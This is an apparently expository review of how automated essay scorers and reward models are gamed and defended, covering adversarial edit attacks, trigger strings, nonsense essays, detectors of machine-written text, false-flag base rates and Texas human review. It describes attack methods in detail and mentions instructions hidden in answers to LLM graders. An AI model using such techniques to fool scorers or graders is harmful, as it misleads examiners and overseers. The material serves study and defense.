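In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) did repeat their attacks after retraining, but on other kinds of text-scoring models. They tested search models, which score how relevant a passage is to a query, and reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's responses. Of the two, reward models are more similar to essay scorers, though they learn from people's choices between two responses rather than from marks.

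For most attacks, a program took a response that people had rejected and edited it until it scored higher than the one they had preferred. The program ran for up to 512 steps, trying up to 256 edited versions at each step and keeping the best. It used three types of edits. Simple edits inserted, deleted or swapped letters and words. Guided swaps used the scoring model's internals to find the most effective replacements. Plausible swaps used a language model to suggest words that fitted the context. A fourth attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a good response, and any rise in score counted as a success.

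The reward model's failure rates were:

| Training | Simple edits | Guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| On simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| On guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| On inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

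The combined training included a fourth method, which makes small changes to the numbers that represent words inside the model. It lowered the model's average accuracy on ordinary comparisons only from 63.3% to 62.9%.

Protection carried over to some extent. Training on simple edits lowered the success of guided swaps, and training on guided swaps lowered the success of simple edits even more. Plausible swaps, which none of the training used, still succeeded at least 96% of the time. The combined training did make them harder to carry out, raising the average number of edits from 49 to 83. The near-perfect protection against inserted sentences was measured on a much easier test, because the program sampled those sentences at random instead of searching for ones that worked.

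Training against one attack sometimes made another more successful. In the models that rerank search results, training on inserted sentences cut that attack's success rate from 21.1% to 0.2%, but raised the rate for simple edits from 94.2% to 96.2% and for guided swaps from 97.9% to 100%. Training on simple edits raised the rate for inserted sentences from 21.1% to 23.0%. These increases are small, but they are a reason for developers to repeat every attack after each retraining, not only the one they meant to stop.

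The high success rates don't predict what students could achieve, because the program could score up to about 131,000 versions of a single response and guided swaps need access to the model's internals. Tamber and colleagues chose this high limit because the models looked misleadingly robust with a lower one. They also didn't ask people whether the plausible swaps had improved the rejected responses, so some of those successes may have been deserved.

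Another of their experiments used a more natural adaptive attacker, a chatbot in training. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, which gradually change their responses to get higher scores, much as a student might with a practice tool. The researchers trained one chatbot with an ordinary reward model and a second with a reward model that had been through the strongest combined training. A separate language model then compared their responses. It rated the second chatbot's better in 46.5% of comparisons and the first's better in 42.5%, with the rest tied. Adversarial training thus gave modest protection against an attacker that kept adjusting to the scorer.

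### Retraining essay scorers

There is less evidence for essay scorers. In *Phrase-Level Adversarial Training for Mitigating Bias in Neural Network-based Automatic Essay Scoring*, Philip and Tashu (2024) altered essays from four ASAP questions. Their program picked the most important sentences, removed a phrase around a key word in each, and had a language model fill the gap. An automatic filter kept only the replacements that seemed typical of essays with the same mark, and each altered essay kept the original's mark.

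On one question, a transformer-based scorer's QWK was 0.613 on the original essays, 0.346 on a mixture of original and altered essays, and 0.610 on such a mixture after retraining. On another question, the figures were 0.856, 0.783 and 0.907. The 0.907 comes from a different test set, with altered essays added and rare marks better represented, so it does not show that retraining improved the marking of honest essays. The same program produced the altered essays for training and testing, so the study does not measure protection against any other kind of alteration.

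These results provide little evidence about gaming in any case. The altered essays keep their original marks, so the training rewards a scorer for giving the same mark when the wording changes. A student gains nothing from an alteration that leaves the mark unchanged. Such training might even make a scorer more overstable by teaching it to ignore changes in wording that should lower the mark.

Kabra and colleagues came closer to testing adversarial training as a defense against gaming. They retrained essay scorers on five kinds of altered essay from their toolkit and found only marginal gains. Their results may differ from ACTA's because essay scoring is a harder task. A short-answer grader has to learn only that a gamed answer is wrong, while an essay scorer has to learn how many points to deduct for a few bad sentences in an otherwise sound essay.

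## Filters that flag suspicious essays, and the human review behind them

An anomaly filter either flags an essay or passes it. It gives no marks, so it doesn't need to be trained on how many points to deduct for each trick. The testing company decides what happens to flagged essays. E-rater's filters, which ETS calls advisories, flag essays that are off-topic or too repetitive, among other things. Cahill and colleagues say that high-stakes tests typically send a flagged essay to a human reader, and they suggest reporting a zero where no reader is available, as on a practice site.

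A filter doesn't change the marks of essays it doesn't flag, so a gamed essay that it misses keeps its mark. A better scorer could take two points off a padded essay, but a filter can only stop the essay or let it through. A false flag does little harm if a person then reads the essay, because an honest student still gets a fair mark, but the student loses all credit if the flag automatically leads to a zero.

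Developers have built filters to detect generated nonsense, text that a particular scorer misjudges, machine-written text and, more recently, instructions to LLM graders hidden in answers. How trustworthy the filters' results are depends heavily on whether the gamed texts used to train and test them came from the same source.

### Generated nonsense

Cahill and colleagues built an e-rater advisory to flag BABEL essays. They used the more than 100,000 BABEL essays they had run through e-rater, covering five writing tasks in three high-stakes tests. For comparison, they chose honest essays on the same questions with a similar spread of e-rater scores. Without that matching, the detector could have separated the two groups partly by score.

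The detector is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the 12 features that e-rater already calculates. Unlike e-rater's linear regression, a tree can use an extreme value as a warning sign.

The researchers trained the forest on a random 80% of the essays and tested it on the rest. It classified all 21,851 BABEL essays and all 19,409 honest ones correctly. This result is less impressive because the same program wrote the BABEL essays in both parts, and even a simple rule based on vocabulary sophistication might have separated them from the honest ones.

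The evidence on false flags is stronger. Cahill and colleagues ran the advisory on 434,656 essays from real exams, and it flagged 90, about one in 4,800. (The abstract's figure of 76 covers only one of the five tasks, as the paper's table shows.) Human raters had judged 58 of the 90 unscorable, given 31 a mark of 1, and given one a 2. The advisory would have sent very few decent essays to a second reader. The experiment can't show how many gamed essays the advisory missed, since nobody knew how many there were.

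A writer who knew about the advisory could replace the rare words with common ones. Cahill and colleagues point out that such nonsense is no more coherent in plain words, but it would lack the feature most useful for detecting it. They didn't test this substitution. It would also tend to lower the essay's score, because e-rater rewards uncommon vocabulary. Using rare words more sparingly seems to gain little. In an earlier experiment they describe, a program swapped up to 5% of an essay's words for longer, rarer synonyms, and e-rater's score stayed the same for 80% to 90% of essays. The advisory may therefore be useful even against people who evade it, if it leads them to use tricks that gain fewer points.

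Cahill and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no BABEL essays for training. It represents each content word as a list of numbers, calculates how similar every pair of words in the essay is, and averages the results. On one GRE-style task, honest essays averaged 0.126 with a standard deviation of 0.014, and BABEL essays averaged 0.096. The groups were even more distinct on three other tasks but overlapped considerably on one that asked candidates to summarize two sources.

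Averaging over the whole essay makes this measure weak against a mixture of sense and nonsense. Suppose a fifth of the content words are nonsense. Then 64% of the word pairs join two sensible words, and the other 36% include at least one nonsense word. If those pairs are as unrelated as the words of a BABEL essay, the essay's average is:

0.64 × 0.126 + 0.36 × 0.096 = 0.115

That is only about 0.8 standard deviations below the honest average. If honest essays follow a bell curve, about 22% of them would score lower, so a threshold strict enough to catch the mixed essay would flag those essays too.

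### Text that a scorer misjudges

Singla and colleagues built two detectors for the faults they had found in neural scorers. One looks for triggers, short strings of words that change the score of almost any essay. When they divided an essay's predicted score among its words, trigger words received about three times as much as ordinary words. They trained a small recurrent network to recognize that pattern using only the words' shares of the score.

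None of the triggers in the test had appeared in training. The detector averaged 94.3% accuracy on test sets in which half the essays contained triggers. On the three questions with detailed results, its accuracy was 90% to 99%, compared with 60% to 74% for a similar network that used representations of the words. The detector can thus recognize new triggers, but the same search procedure produced both the training and test triggers. Singla and colleagues didn't search for triggers that raise the score while spreading the credit over many words, which an attacker who knew how the detector worked might do.

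Accuracy on a test set where half the essays are gamed also hides a high false-flag rate. On a question about library censorship, the detector caught 99% of the essays with triggers, and 84% of its flags were right. With 300 essays of each kind, that is 297 correct flags and about 57 wrong ones, so the detector flagged 19% of honest essays. Even on the best of the three questions, it flagged about 4% of them by the same calculation.

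The other detector looks for text on which a scorer is overstable, such as nonsense that keeps a high mark. It uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

Perplexity = exp(average over the words of −log p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each word. If every word had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Singla and colleagues trained GPT-2 on honest essays, calculated each essay's perplexity, and used a method called an isolation forest to find unusual values. The method splits the range of values at random, over and over, and counts the splits needed to separate one value from all the others:

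Anomaly score = 2^(−average number of splits ÷ typical number of splits)

An ordinary essay scores about 0.5. One that needs only a third of the typical number of splits scores 0.79. The shares of essays that the detector classified correctly were:

| Type of question | Honest | Shuffled | Synonyms swapped in | BABEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 99.1% | 100% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Response to a reading | 99.6% | 98% | 80% | 100% |
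| Story | 99.3% | 98.9% | 83% | 100% |

The training included no gamed essays, so these results can't come from recognizing a familiar generator. The shuffling figures need some caution because the study reordered both words and sentences, and its results don't separate the two. Scrambling words should raise perplexity sharply, but moving whole sentences changes it much less. When Laban and colleagues used GPT-2 to detect moved sentences, it had the original text for comparison, which an exam board does not have.

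The detector's performance on fluent machine-written text is also unknown. Such text tends to have low perplexity, because language models assign high probability to most of its words. An isolation forest can flag unusually low values as well as high ones, so it might catch some of these essays, but only if honest writers rarely produce equally predictable text.

Singla and colleagues also ran a pilot at a large language-testing company, where three testing experts and 20 potential test takers wrote attacks on the company's scorer, using the researchers' own tests as a guide. The detectors caught an average of 92% of attacks that used repetition, triggers, invented words or nonsense, and their F1 of 0.89 implies that about 86% of those flags were correct. They caught only 52% of attacks that used bad grammar or repeated part of the question, and more than half of those flags were wrong. Honest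 candidates also make grammar mistakes, and many begin an answer by repeating part of the question, which the marking rules allow.

The pilot is better evidence than a test on essays generated by a program. But the 2021 paper doesn't report how many essays the participants wrote, whether they knew how the detectors worked, or whether they could revise an essay after it was flagged. In the 2023 journal version, Singla and colleagues still describe the detectors as highly accurate. That conclusion applies mainly to attacks they had anticipated.

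### Machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text have the same problem with unfamiliar sources. In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, Hao (2026), who works at ETS, tested them on two public GRE questions. Hao had seven OpenAI models write 200 essays on each question and sampled 100 human essays per question. Hao then trained a separate detector for each model to tell that model's essays from human ones, using GPT-2's perplexity for the whole essay and for its sentences.

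The study reports AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written essay a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen human-written one. An AUC of 1 means the detector separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detector's training essays | Tested on GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1 and o3-mini | Tested on o4-mini and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| From one of the first five models | Above 0.8, often above 0.9 | Poor |
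| From o4-mini or GPT-5 | Poor | Good |
| From all seven models | Very good | Very good |

A detector could thus fail on a new model from the same company. Training on essays from all seven models fixed the problem, but the test of that detector included no model missing from its training data. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so a detector in use now also has to work on models released since then. Hao expects even larger gaps between different companies' models and recommends training on essays from all available models.

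A high AUC also doesn't guarantee an acceptable false-flag rate. An exam board might tolerate a few false flags per thousand essays, but the test set contained only 100 human essays. A detector that flagged none of them could still wrongly flag up to about 3% of human essays in actual use.

Editing makes detection much harder. Hao concludes that no general method can reliably identify text that a language model wrote and a person then substantially revised. Exams with a small, fixed set of questions are a partial exception. The testing company can generate perhaps 200 machine essays for each question and check candidates' essays for long overlaps with them. Hao considers early results promising but gives no detection rate. The method would probably miss an essay that kept the machine's ideas but reworded its sentences.

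Keystroke records provide evidence that the text alone can't. People who compose as they type pause, write in bursts and go back to revise, while people who paste or copy out a finished text mostly don't. Hao reports that several recent studies successfully used these patterns to distinguish original writing from copied text. Keystroke records are useful in a supervised exam on the company's own software, but not for homework submitted as a finished file.

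Fairness depends on how developers build the detector. An early study on a small data set found that public detectors wrongly flagged non-native English speakers more often. Later work on a large data set found that carefully developed detectors can avoid this bias. Hao advises against relying on a detector alone, whether or not it is biased, partly because two detectors can give different results for the same essay.

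Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not show whether an essay lacks content or was memorized. A language model can write a well-argued essay, and a person can fill two pages with almost no content. A memorized essay by a human coach would pass the detector, while a flagged essay could have been memorized weeks earlier or copied from a hidden phone.

### Why most flags can be wrong

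Gamed essays are probably a small minority in most exams, so even a low false-flag rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 essays are gamed, and a filter catches 95% of those and falsely flags 0.4% of the rest. The share of its flags that are right is:

Correct flags ÷ all flags = 950 ÷ (950 + 0.004 × 999,000) = 950 ÷ 4,946 = 19%

Now suppose attackers learn about the filter and it catches only 20% of the gamed essays:

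| | Before attackers adapt | After attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed essays flagged | 950 | 200 |
| Gamed essays missed | 50 | 800 |
| Honest essays flagged | 3,996 | 3,996 |
| All flags | 4,946 | 4,196 |
| Flags that are right | 19% | 5% |

About one in five flagged essays is actually gamed at first, and about one in twenty afterward. The total number of flags falls by only 15%, even though the number of gamed essays the filter misses rises sixteenfold. A company that monitored only the number of flags could mistake the drop for ordinary variation. To notice the problem, it would have to track how many flagged essays readers judge to be gamed.

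The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how often the filter flags honest essays. At the BABEL advisory's false-flag rate of about 0.02%, the filter would flag roughly 200 honest essays, and 82% of its flags would be correct before attackers adapted. At the 4% rate of Singla and colleagues' trigger detector on its best question, only about one flag in 43 would be correct.

Human reviewers can easily clear an honest essay that was flagged as nonsense, because they will see at once that it makes sense. If the essay was flagged as machine-written, they can't settle the matter just by reading it. Keystroke records or a video of the exam can help, but without such evidence the reviewer may only be guessing, as the filter was.

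### Which essays people review

Filters are only one way to choose essays for human readers. In spring 2024, Texas's scoring engine marked all 9.7 million written responses on the state's reading tests, and human marks replaced the engine's on 28.2% of them. The Texas Education Agency gives three reasons for sending responses to people:

| Reason for human review | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Random check | 9.6% |
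| Unusual text or scores | 2.3% |
| Low confidence in the engine's mark | 16.4% |

The random check is the only one that an attacker can't influence. If people read 10% of all essays at random, about 100 of 1,000 gamed essays will get a human mark, however clever they are. The other 900 will keep the machine's mark unless another check catches them. If 22 candidates used the same memorized text, the chance that a person would read at least one of their essays is 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90%. But a reader who sees only one of those essays may not recognize it as part of a pattern.

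Low-confidence review is designed for responses the engine has trouble scoring, not for gaming. The engine's confidence score predicts whether its mark will match a human's, and each version of the engine sends people roughly the tenth of responses with the lowest confidence scores. Texas used two versions during the testing period, so the total share was above 10%. Many of these responses lie on the border between two marks, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). If the engine rates a 3 and a 4 as almost equally likely, a person should decide. A gamed essay with all the surface signs of a 6 may be nowhere near a border, so the engine could give it the wrong mark with high confidence.

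How Texas prepares the training data may add to this risk. The state updates the engine during testing with human marks from the random check, after removing responses that readers have labeled as off-topic, insufficient or lacking original writing, among other faults. Removing them may help the engine learn the ordinary scoring scale, but it also takes away some of the examples that could train it to recognize gaming. The state's agreement figures exclude these responses too.

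Flags for unusual text can work very well when the fault is common. One Texas flag picks out responses made up mostly of words that were not in the engine's training data. On one third-grade question, it flagged 12,618 responses, about 3.5% of the total, and expert readers gave 99% of them a zero. The agency is considering letting the engine handle such responses on its own. This flag is right more often than the filter in the base-rate example partly because unscorable answers are far more common on this question than gamed essays are in that example. Its high success rate is therefore little evidence of how well a filter would work against rare, skillful gaming.

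Texas gives a zero, without human review, to responses flagged as very short or mostly repeated text, and to essays flagged as copied mainly from the reading passage or the question. In grades 3 to 6, the copying flag caught between 2.9% and 6.1% of essays, while the repetition flag caught a share that rounds to 0.0%. Students may rarely repeat text, or the check may miss repetition with small changes. The state publishes some of the limits, so a student or coach could find out how much copying triggers a zero.

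Comparing a human mark with the machine's mark on every essay is the strongest of these checks. Cahill and colleagues report that on tests such as the GRE, an essay goes to expert readers when e-rater's prediction is far from a human rater's mark, and ETS typically discards the e-rater score. A BABEL essay that gets a 5 from the machine and a 1 from the reader wouldn't benefit. Gaming may still raise a score slightly. If an exam averages the two marks unless they differ by more than a point, an essay that gets a 4 from the machine and a 3 from the reader ends up with 3.5.

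Having a person read every essay removes much of the saving from automated scoring. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Texas expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers in 2024, down from about 6,000 the year before. Scoring everything by hand would require four to five times as many people and cost $15 million to $20 million more a year, according to the state's comments to Menchaca (2026) for *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*.

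### Rescoring in Texas

People still reviewed about a quarter of Texas scores in 2026. Schools and parents could also ask for a human rescore. Menchaca reports that requests to rescore written responses on reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The 2026 requests led the state to raise more than 13,300 reading scores, roughly one for every five requests.

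Of the scores that went up, the engine had given 58% and people had given 42%. People had scored only about a quarter of all responses, so their scores were overrepresented among those raised. This doesn't show that human readers were less accurate than the engine, because they receive many of the borderline responses, on which a second reader is more likely to disagree, and schools didn't choose at random which responses to send.

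The low share of corrections isn't an error rate either. More than 3.2 million students took the tests, and fewer than 0.5% of all written responses changed score, according to *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), San Angelo LIVE!'s reprint of Menchaca's report. If each student wrote three responses, as in 2024, and every request covered all three, people rechecked only about 2% of the responses. These figures don't show how accurately the other 98% were scored. A separate review in 2026 gave extra credit to about 27,200 students, but it concerned very brief typed answers that the engine had not scored (Menchaca, 2026, *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*).

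Rescoring requests reveal scores that are too low, because nobody has a reason to challenge one that is too high. The state charges a fee but waives it if the score changes, which encourages schools to choose responses that seem underscored. One Dallas high school sent in 59 students' tests, and 22 came back with higher scores, which moved seven students from failing to passing, according to the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. A student who had fooled the engine would have kept the score, so even 64,489 requests provide almost no evidence about gaming.

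The random check could provide such evidence, because it produces both a machine mark and an independent human one. In the 2024 sample, the two marks differed by more than one point on 7% to 13% of essays, depending on the question and the criterion, with criteria scored from 0 to 4 or 0 to 6. The published figures combine essays that the engine scored too high with those it scored too low. A direct search for gaming would separate the two groups and have new readers look for shared tricks among the most overscored essays.

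Extra reviews would find more gamed essays if they focused on essays with high machine scores. Suppose the 1,000 gamed essays in the earlier example are all among 50,000 that got the top mark. A random sample of 3,000 from all one million essays would contain about three gamed essays, while a sample of 3,000 from the top group would contain about 60.

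## Fluent, on-topic essays with little content

Readers who check high-scoring essays for shared tricks will also find some that use none. These essays are grammatical, coherent, on topic and of normal length, but they offer little argument, evidence or information. Students wrote such essays long before language models existed, but a model can now produce them on request.

### Three cases that need different defenses

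Debates about AI in essay scoring often treat three situations as one:

| Case | Does a high score fit the text? | Does it fit the student? | What could help in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes a good essay | Yes | No | Supervision, keystroke records, detectors of machine-written text |
| A model writes an empty essay | No | No | A scorer or reader that judges evidence and reasoning |
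| A candidate memorizes a model-written template and adapts it in the exam room | Only if the candidate adds real content | Only for the added part | Comparison with other candidates' essays, and close attention to the added content |

In the first case the problem is authorship, which a better scorer can't solve. This problem is common where nobody supervises the writing. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran a commercial detector on 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants had at least one essay that the detector classified as mainly machine-written, although the program prohibited AI use.

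In the second case, the score is wrong no matter who wrote the essay. A scorer that judged content well would correct the error without having to identify the author.

Supervision doesn't prevent the third case, since the candidate memorizes the template beforehand. Comparing candidates' essays works best when many candidates have learned the same template, but a language model can write a different one for each candidate, which would leave little shared wording to find.

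### Why order, relevance and length don't reveal it

Two short passages about an imaginary town show what is missing from content-poor text. The first gives evidence:

> The town should open its library on Sundays. When it tried this last spring, 140 people came on an average Sunday, compared with 90 on a Monday. Many were shift workers who could not come on weekdays. Closing on Mondays instead would cover the cost.

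The second only restates its claim:

> The town should open its library on Sundays. Opening on Sundays would be a valuable step for the whole community. Residents would benefit greatly from a library that welcomed them on that day. For this reason, Sunday opening is the right choice for the town.

Both passages have four sentences, 45 words and no errors. A duplicate check would pass the second passage because no sentence appears twice. A coherence model might score it higher than the first, since every sentence is about Sunday opening, while the first passage moves from attendance to shift workers to cost. A relevance check would find the question's words throughout, and a filter for unusual vocabulary or improbable text would flag nothing.

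These defenses rely on detecting some kind of disorder, and the second passage has none. Adversarial training on fluent but empty essays could work in principle, but the gamed texts in experiments so far were mostly nonsense or damaged essays. The closest examples, GPT-2's answers and ChatGPT's case summaries, were responses to short-answer questions.

Ordinary training data may not help a scorer much in recognizing fluent essays with little content. Students with little to say often write short essays with many errors, so a scorer can learn to give such essays low marks without learning to assess evidence. It needs examples of essays whose content is much better or worse than their writing, and honest students may produce few of these.

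### How e-rater marks model-written essays

ETS has tested its own scorer, e-rater, on machine-written essays. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten language models answer each of two GRE questions 100 times, producing 2,000 essays. The models received the ordinary exam question and an instruction to write about 500 words. Professional GRE raters scored the essays from 0 to 6 without knowing that any were machine-written, and e-rater scored the same essays.

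| Model | Human average | E-rater average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.85 | 4.53 | 0.68 |
| Llama (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

E-rater also scored the other four models' essays higher than the human raters did, by 0.58 to 0.69 points on average. It gave every GPT-4o essay a 5 or a 6, while the human raters gave 39% of them a 4 or lower. The most extreme result was for the oldest Llama model. Human raters gave 78% of its essays a 2 or lower, and e-rater gave 78.5% of them a 4 or higher. We can't tell from the low human scores alone what was wrong with those essays, which may have been rambling rather than fluent but empty.

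Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, attributes the difference to e-rater's training on human essays. Students who write accurate, well-organized prose often reason well too, but a language model can produce such prose without the reasoning.

A simplified example shows how a scorer can be right about students and wrong about models. Suppose readers base 30% of an essay's mark on polish and 70% on reasoning, each rated from 1 to 6. Suppose also that students with a given level of polish have, on average, the same level of reasoning. A scorer that measures only polish can then use that value as the mark, and it will match the readers on average. An essay with a 6 for polish and a 4 for reasoning breaks the pattern:

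Readers' mark = 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.6

Scorer's mark = 6

The features that Zhong and colleagues report only partly fit this account. Essays from all ten models had fewer errors in mechanics (such as punctuation and capitalization) and usage (such as articles) than 200 human essays from 2021. Eight of the ten models did worse than people on style, which includes word repetition. The human essays also had higher values for development than those of every model except the oldest Llama.

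E-rater's development feature measures only how long an essay's discourse units are, though the researchers interpret the human advantage on it as a strength in structure and coherence. Converted from e-rater's logarithmic scale, the averages correspond to about 73 words per unit for people, 44 for GPT-4o and 84 for the oldest Llama. The oldest Llama's essays had the highest development values but received the lowest marks from human raters.

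A second possible explanation for part of the gap between e-rater and the human GRE raters is that the raters recognized some of the essays as machine-written and marked them down. They didn't know the source, but each question had 1,000 machine-written answers, many of them similar in meaning. In a study by Isley and colleagues, five admissions officers rated up to 100 essays each, half of them probably machine-written, and guessed which ones were. Their guesses had an AUC of 0.70, well above chance. They gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were machine-written, even after the researchers adjusted for measured quality and likely source.

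Hao writes that the results don't mean e-rater is flawed, because generative AI has changed the assumptions behind it. *AI-generated Essays* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the paper, describes the results as limitations of existing scorers. The difference doesn't matter to a student deciding what to submit. Hao argues that future scorers should give more weight to evidence, reasoning and depth of analysis, and that the problem mainly concerns unsupervised writing.

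*Augmenting AI scoring of essays with GPT-generated responses* (Zhang, Badola and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with suitable instructions, could produce essays with surface features similar to those of students' essays. A filter that flagged only unusually polished writing might miss these.

### A generic essay that scored 800 out of 1,000

People can fabricate an essay without a language model. Silveira and colleagues tested their scorers for Brazil's national exam on a conclusion unrelated to any particular question, copied into seven paragraphs. The BERT scorer gave it 800 out of 1,000, and the Phi-3 scorer gave it 560, just short of the passing score of 600.

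The exam has five criteria worth up to 200 points each, and the BERT scorer gave the essay 160 on every one, for a total of 800. The researchers regard 800 as effectively this scorer's maximum, because it had trained on few perfect marks. On the fifth criterion, which concerns the conclusion, the scorer had given zero to eight of the nine other fabricated essays and 40 to the ninth. Text that resembled a conclusion was apparently enough to raise the mark to 160, although it concluded no argument.

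To design their fabricated essays, Silveira and colleagues trained a simple regression on 72 measurable text features and looked at which it weighted most. This was meant to imitate what students might work out by comparing their marks, and it required no access to the neural scorers' internals.

The 440 that Gemini gave to a single copy of the paragraph is better evidence than the 800 of how a scorer treats text with little content. The essay that scored 800 was also extremely repetitive, so a duplicate check would catch it. A duplicate check would find nothing in the single copy, which still earned almost half the available points without addressing a question. No human readers marked it, but it is hard to see how it could deserve that much.

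### Whether model graders favor model-written prose

A large language model can in principle assess evidence that e-rater's features don't measure. It may also prefer text that resembles its own. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) had several models write essays on the questions from two public essay collections, then had models grade both the machine-written and the human essays. For five graders, the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were:

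| Grader | Human essays | Essays by the five models | Essays by the grader itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.536 | 0.719 | 0.702 |
| GPT-4o | 0.472 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.520 | 0.631 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.535 | 0.686 | 0.724 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.507 | 0.610 | 0.597 |

In 24 of the 25 combinations of grader and writer, the model's essays scored higher than the human ones. The exception was Llama 3 grading Qwen's essays, which it gave 0.484. Only Llama 3 and Qwen rated their own essays highest, and DeepSeek rated its own lowest of the five, so if this is a bias, it is mostly toward machine-written prose in general. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), which is about feedback on students' work, likewise cites research in which the preference persisted when a different model did the judging, and suggests calling it familiarity bias.

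However, no human readers marked the machine-written essays, so those essays may have been better. An older study, *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation* (2023), found that transformer-based scorers trained only on human essays could give higher marks to some kinds of GPT text, possibly because the text was familiar to the scorers. That study also had no human marks for the GPT essays.

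In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for an Estonian 12th-grade exam and then graded them. Nineteen got the full 27 points and the other got 26. With the same fairly strict instructions, GPT-4.1 gave 764 real students an average of 18.2, while human raters gave them about 14. No student essay got full marks from both of its human raters.

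The grader thus scored students about four points too high, and its perfect scores for its own essays may be inflated by a similar amount. But the writing model had received the marking criteria rewritten as advice, so it had instructions on what to include. Without human marks, the experiment can't distinguish a good essay from one that merely scores well with this grader.

Model graders are not always more generous than human graders marking the same texts. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) compared a certified human grader with a model grader on 989 essay answers that 23 models had written for a financial analysts' exam. The human grader scored the answers 5.6 points higher on average. The study attributes part of this difference to the grading instructions. The questions also test specific financial knowledge, which may leave less room for fluent generalities.

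Model-written essays can also gain an advantage when the grader has no preference for their style. Kucia and colleagues found that model graders were often harsher than people on grammar and conventions. Mathew and colleagues found that model graders gave lower marks than people to longer essays with minor language errors. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), essay scores fell when the wording was informal or resembled that of a non-native speaker. An error-free essay from a language model avoids these deductions, so it scores higher relative to students' essays.

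Kucia and colleagues suggest estimating a grader's average error from a small human-marked sample and correcting for it. That would make the average mark fairer, but adding half a point to every essay's grammar mark wouldn't change the gap between a polished essay and an error-prone one, unless the polished essay already has the maximum mark.

Essays with little content may also benefit from AI graders' leniency toward weak work. The University of Cambridge researchers found that AI gave several points more than human markers to university essays that humans had marked at 50, and several points less to those marked at 75. Cardiff University also found that AI marks were closer to the middle than human marks.

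One provider of AI marking is more optimistic. *The black box of AI assessment*, by Christodoulou and Wheadon, reports that the company's AI judges agree with people about which of two pieces of children's writing is better 82% to 83% of the time, while two people agree 85% of the time. Christodoulou could not think of a systematic way to game the judges. But as with QWK, agreement on honest writing doesn't measure resistance to gaming, and the company had not yet run the adversarial tests it was considering. People see every piece twice in its system, so they may notice a bad AI judgment.

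The design of the scorer may matter more than whether it contains a language model. Walsh and Ivan built their scorer to look for specific behaviors, and restating the scenario earned nothing, though a stock sentence raised scores slightly. But they added empty text to answers that already had content, so their results may not apply to a student who uses a model to write an essay with no content.

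### A test that isolates content

None of these comparisons changed the content of an essay while keeping its fluency constant. *Beyond Agreement* (2024) provides a method to build on. It alters one property of an essay at a time and averages the change in the machine's score over all the test essays. A content-removal test would do the same with evidence and add human marks for every version:

1. Choose essays that each contain four separate pieces of evidence, some by students and some by language models.
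2. Remove the pieces one at a time, in random order, and replace each with a restatement of the claim of about the same length.
3. Check that all five versions match in length, number of errors, reading level and closeness to the question.
4. Have trained raters mark the versions without knowing how much evidence the evaluator has removed. No rater marks two versions of the same essay.
5. Score every version by machine and compare how quickly the two sets of marks fall.

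The random order keeps the strongest piece of evidence from always being removed last. Separate readers should also rate the versions for fluency alone, because a clumsy replacement sentence would lower marks for a reason other than the missing evidence.

Suppose 60 essays produce these invented averages on a scale from 1 to 6:

| Pieces of evidence left | Human mark | Machine mark | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
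| 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

The slope of the best-fitting straight line gives the average number of points that one piece of evidence is worth. With five evenly spaced versions, it is:

Slope = (2 × mark with 4 pieces + mark with 3 − mark with 1 − 2 × mark with 0) ÷ 10

Human slope = (10.0 + 4.5 − 3.2 − 4.8) ÷ 10 = 0.65

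Machine slope = (10.2 + 5.0 − 4.9 − 9.6) ÷ 10 = 0.07

Each additional piece of evidence raises the readers' score by about two-thirds of a point and barely changes the machine's. An evaluator who tested only the original essays would have seen a difference of 0.1 and concluded that the scorer worked well. If the difference between the readers' and the machine's slopes had a standard deviation of 0.4 across essays, the average difference of 0.58 would have a standard error of about 0.05, so chance could not explain it.

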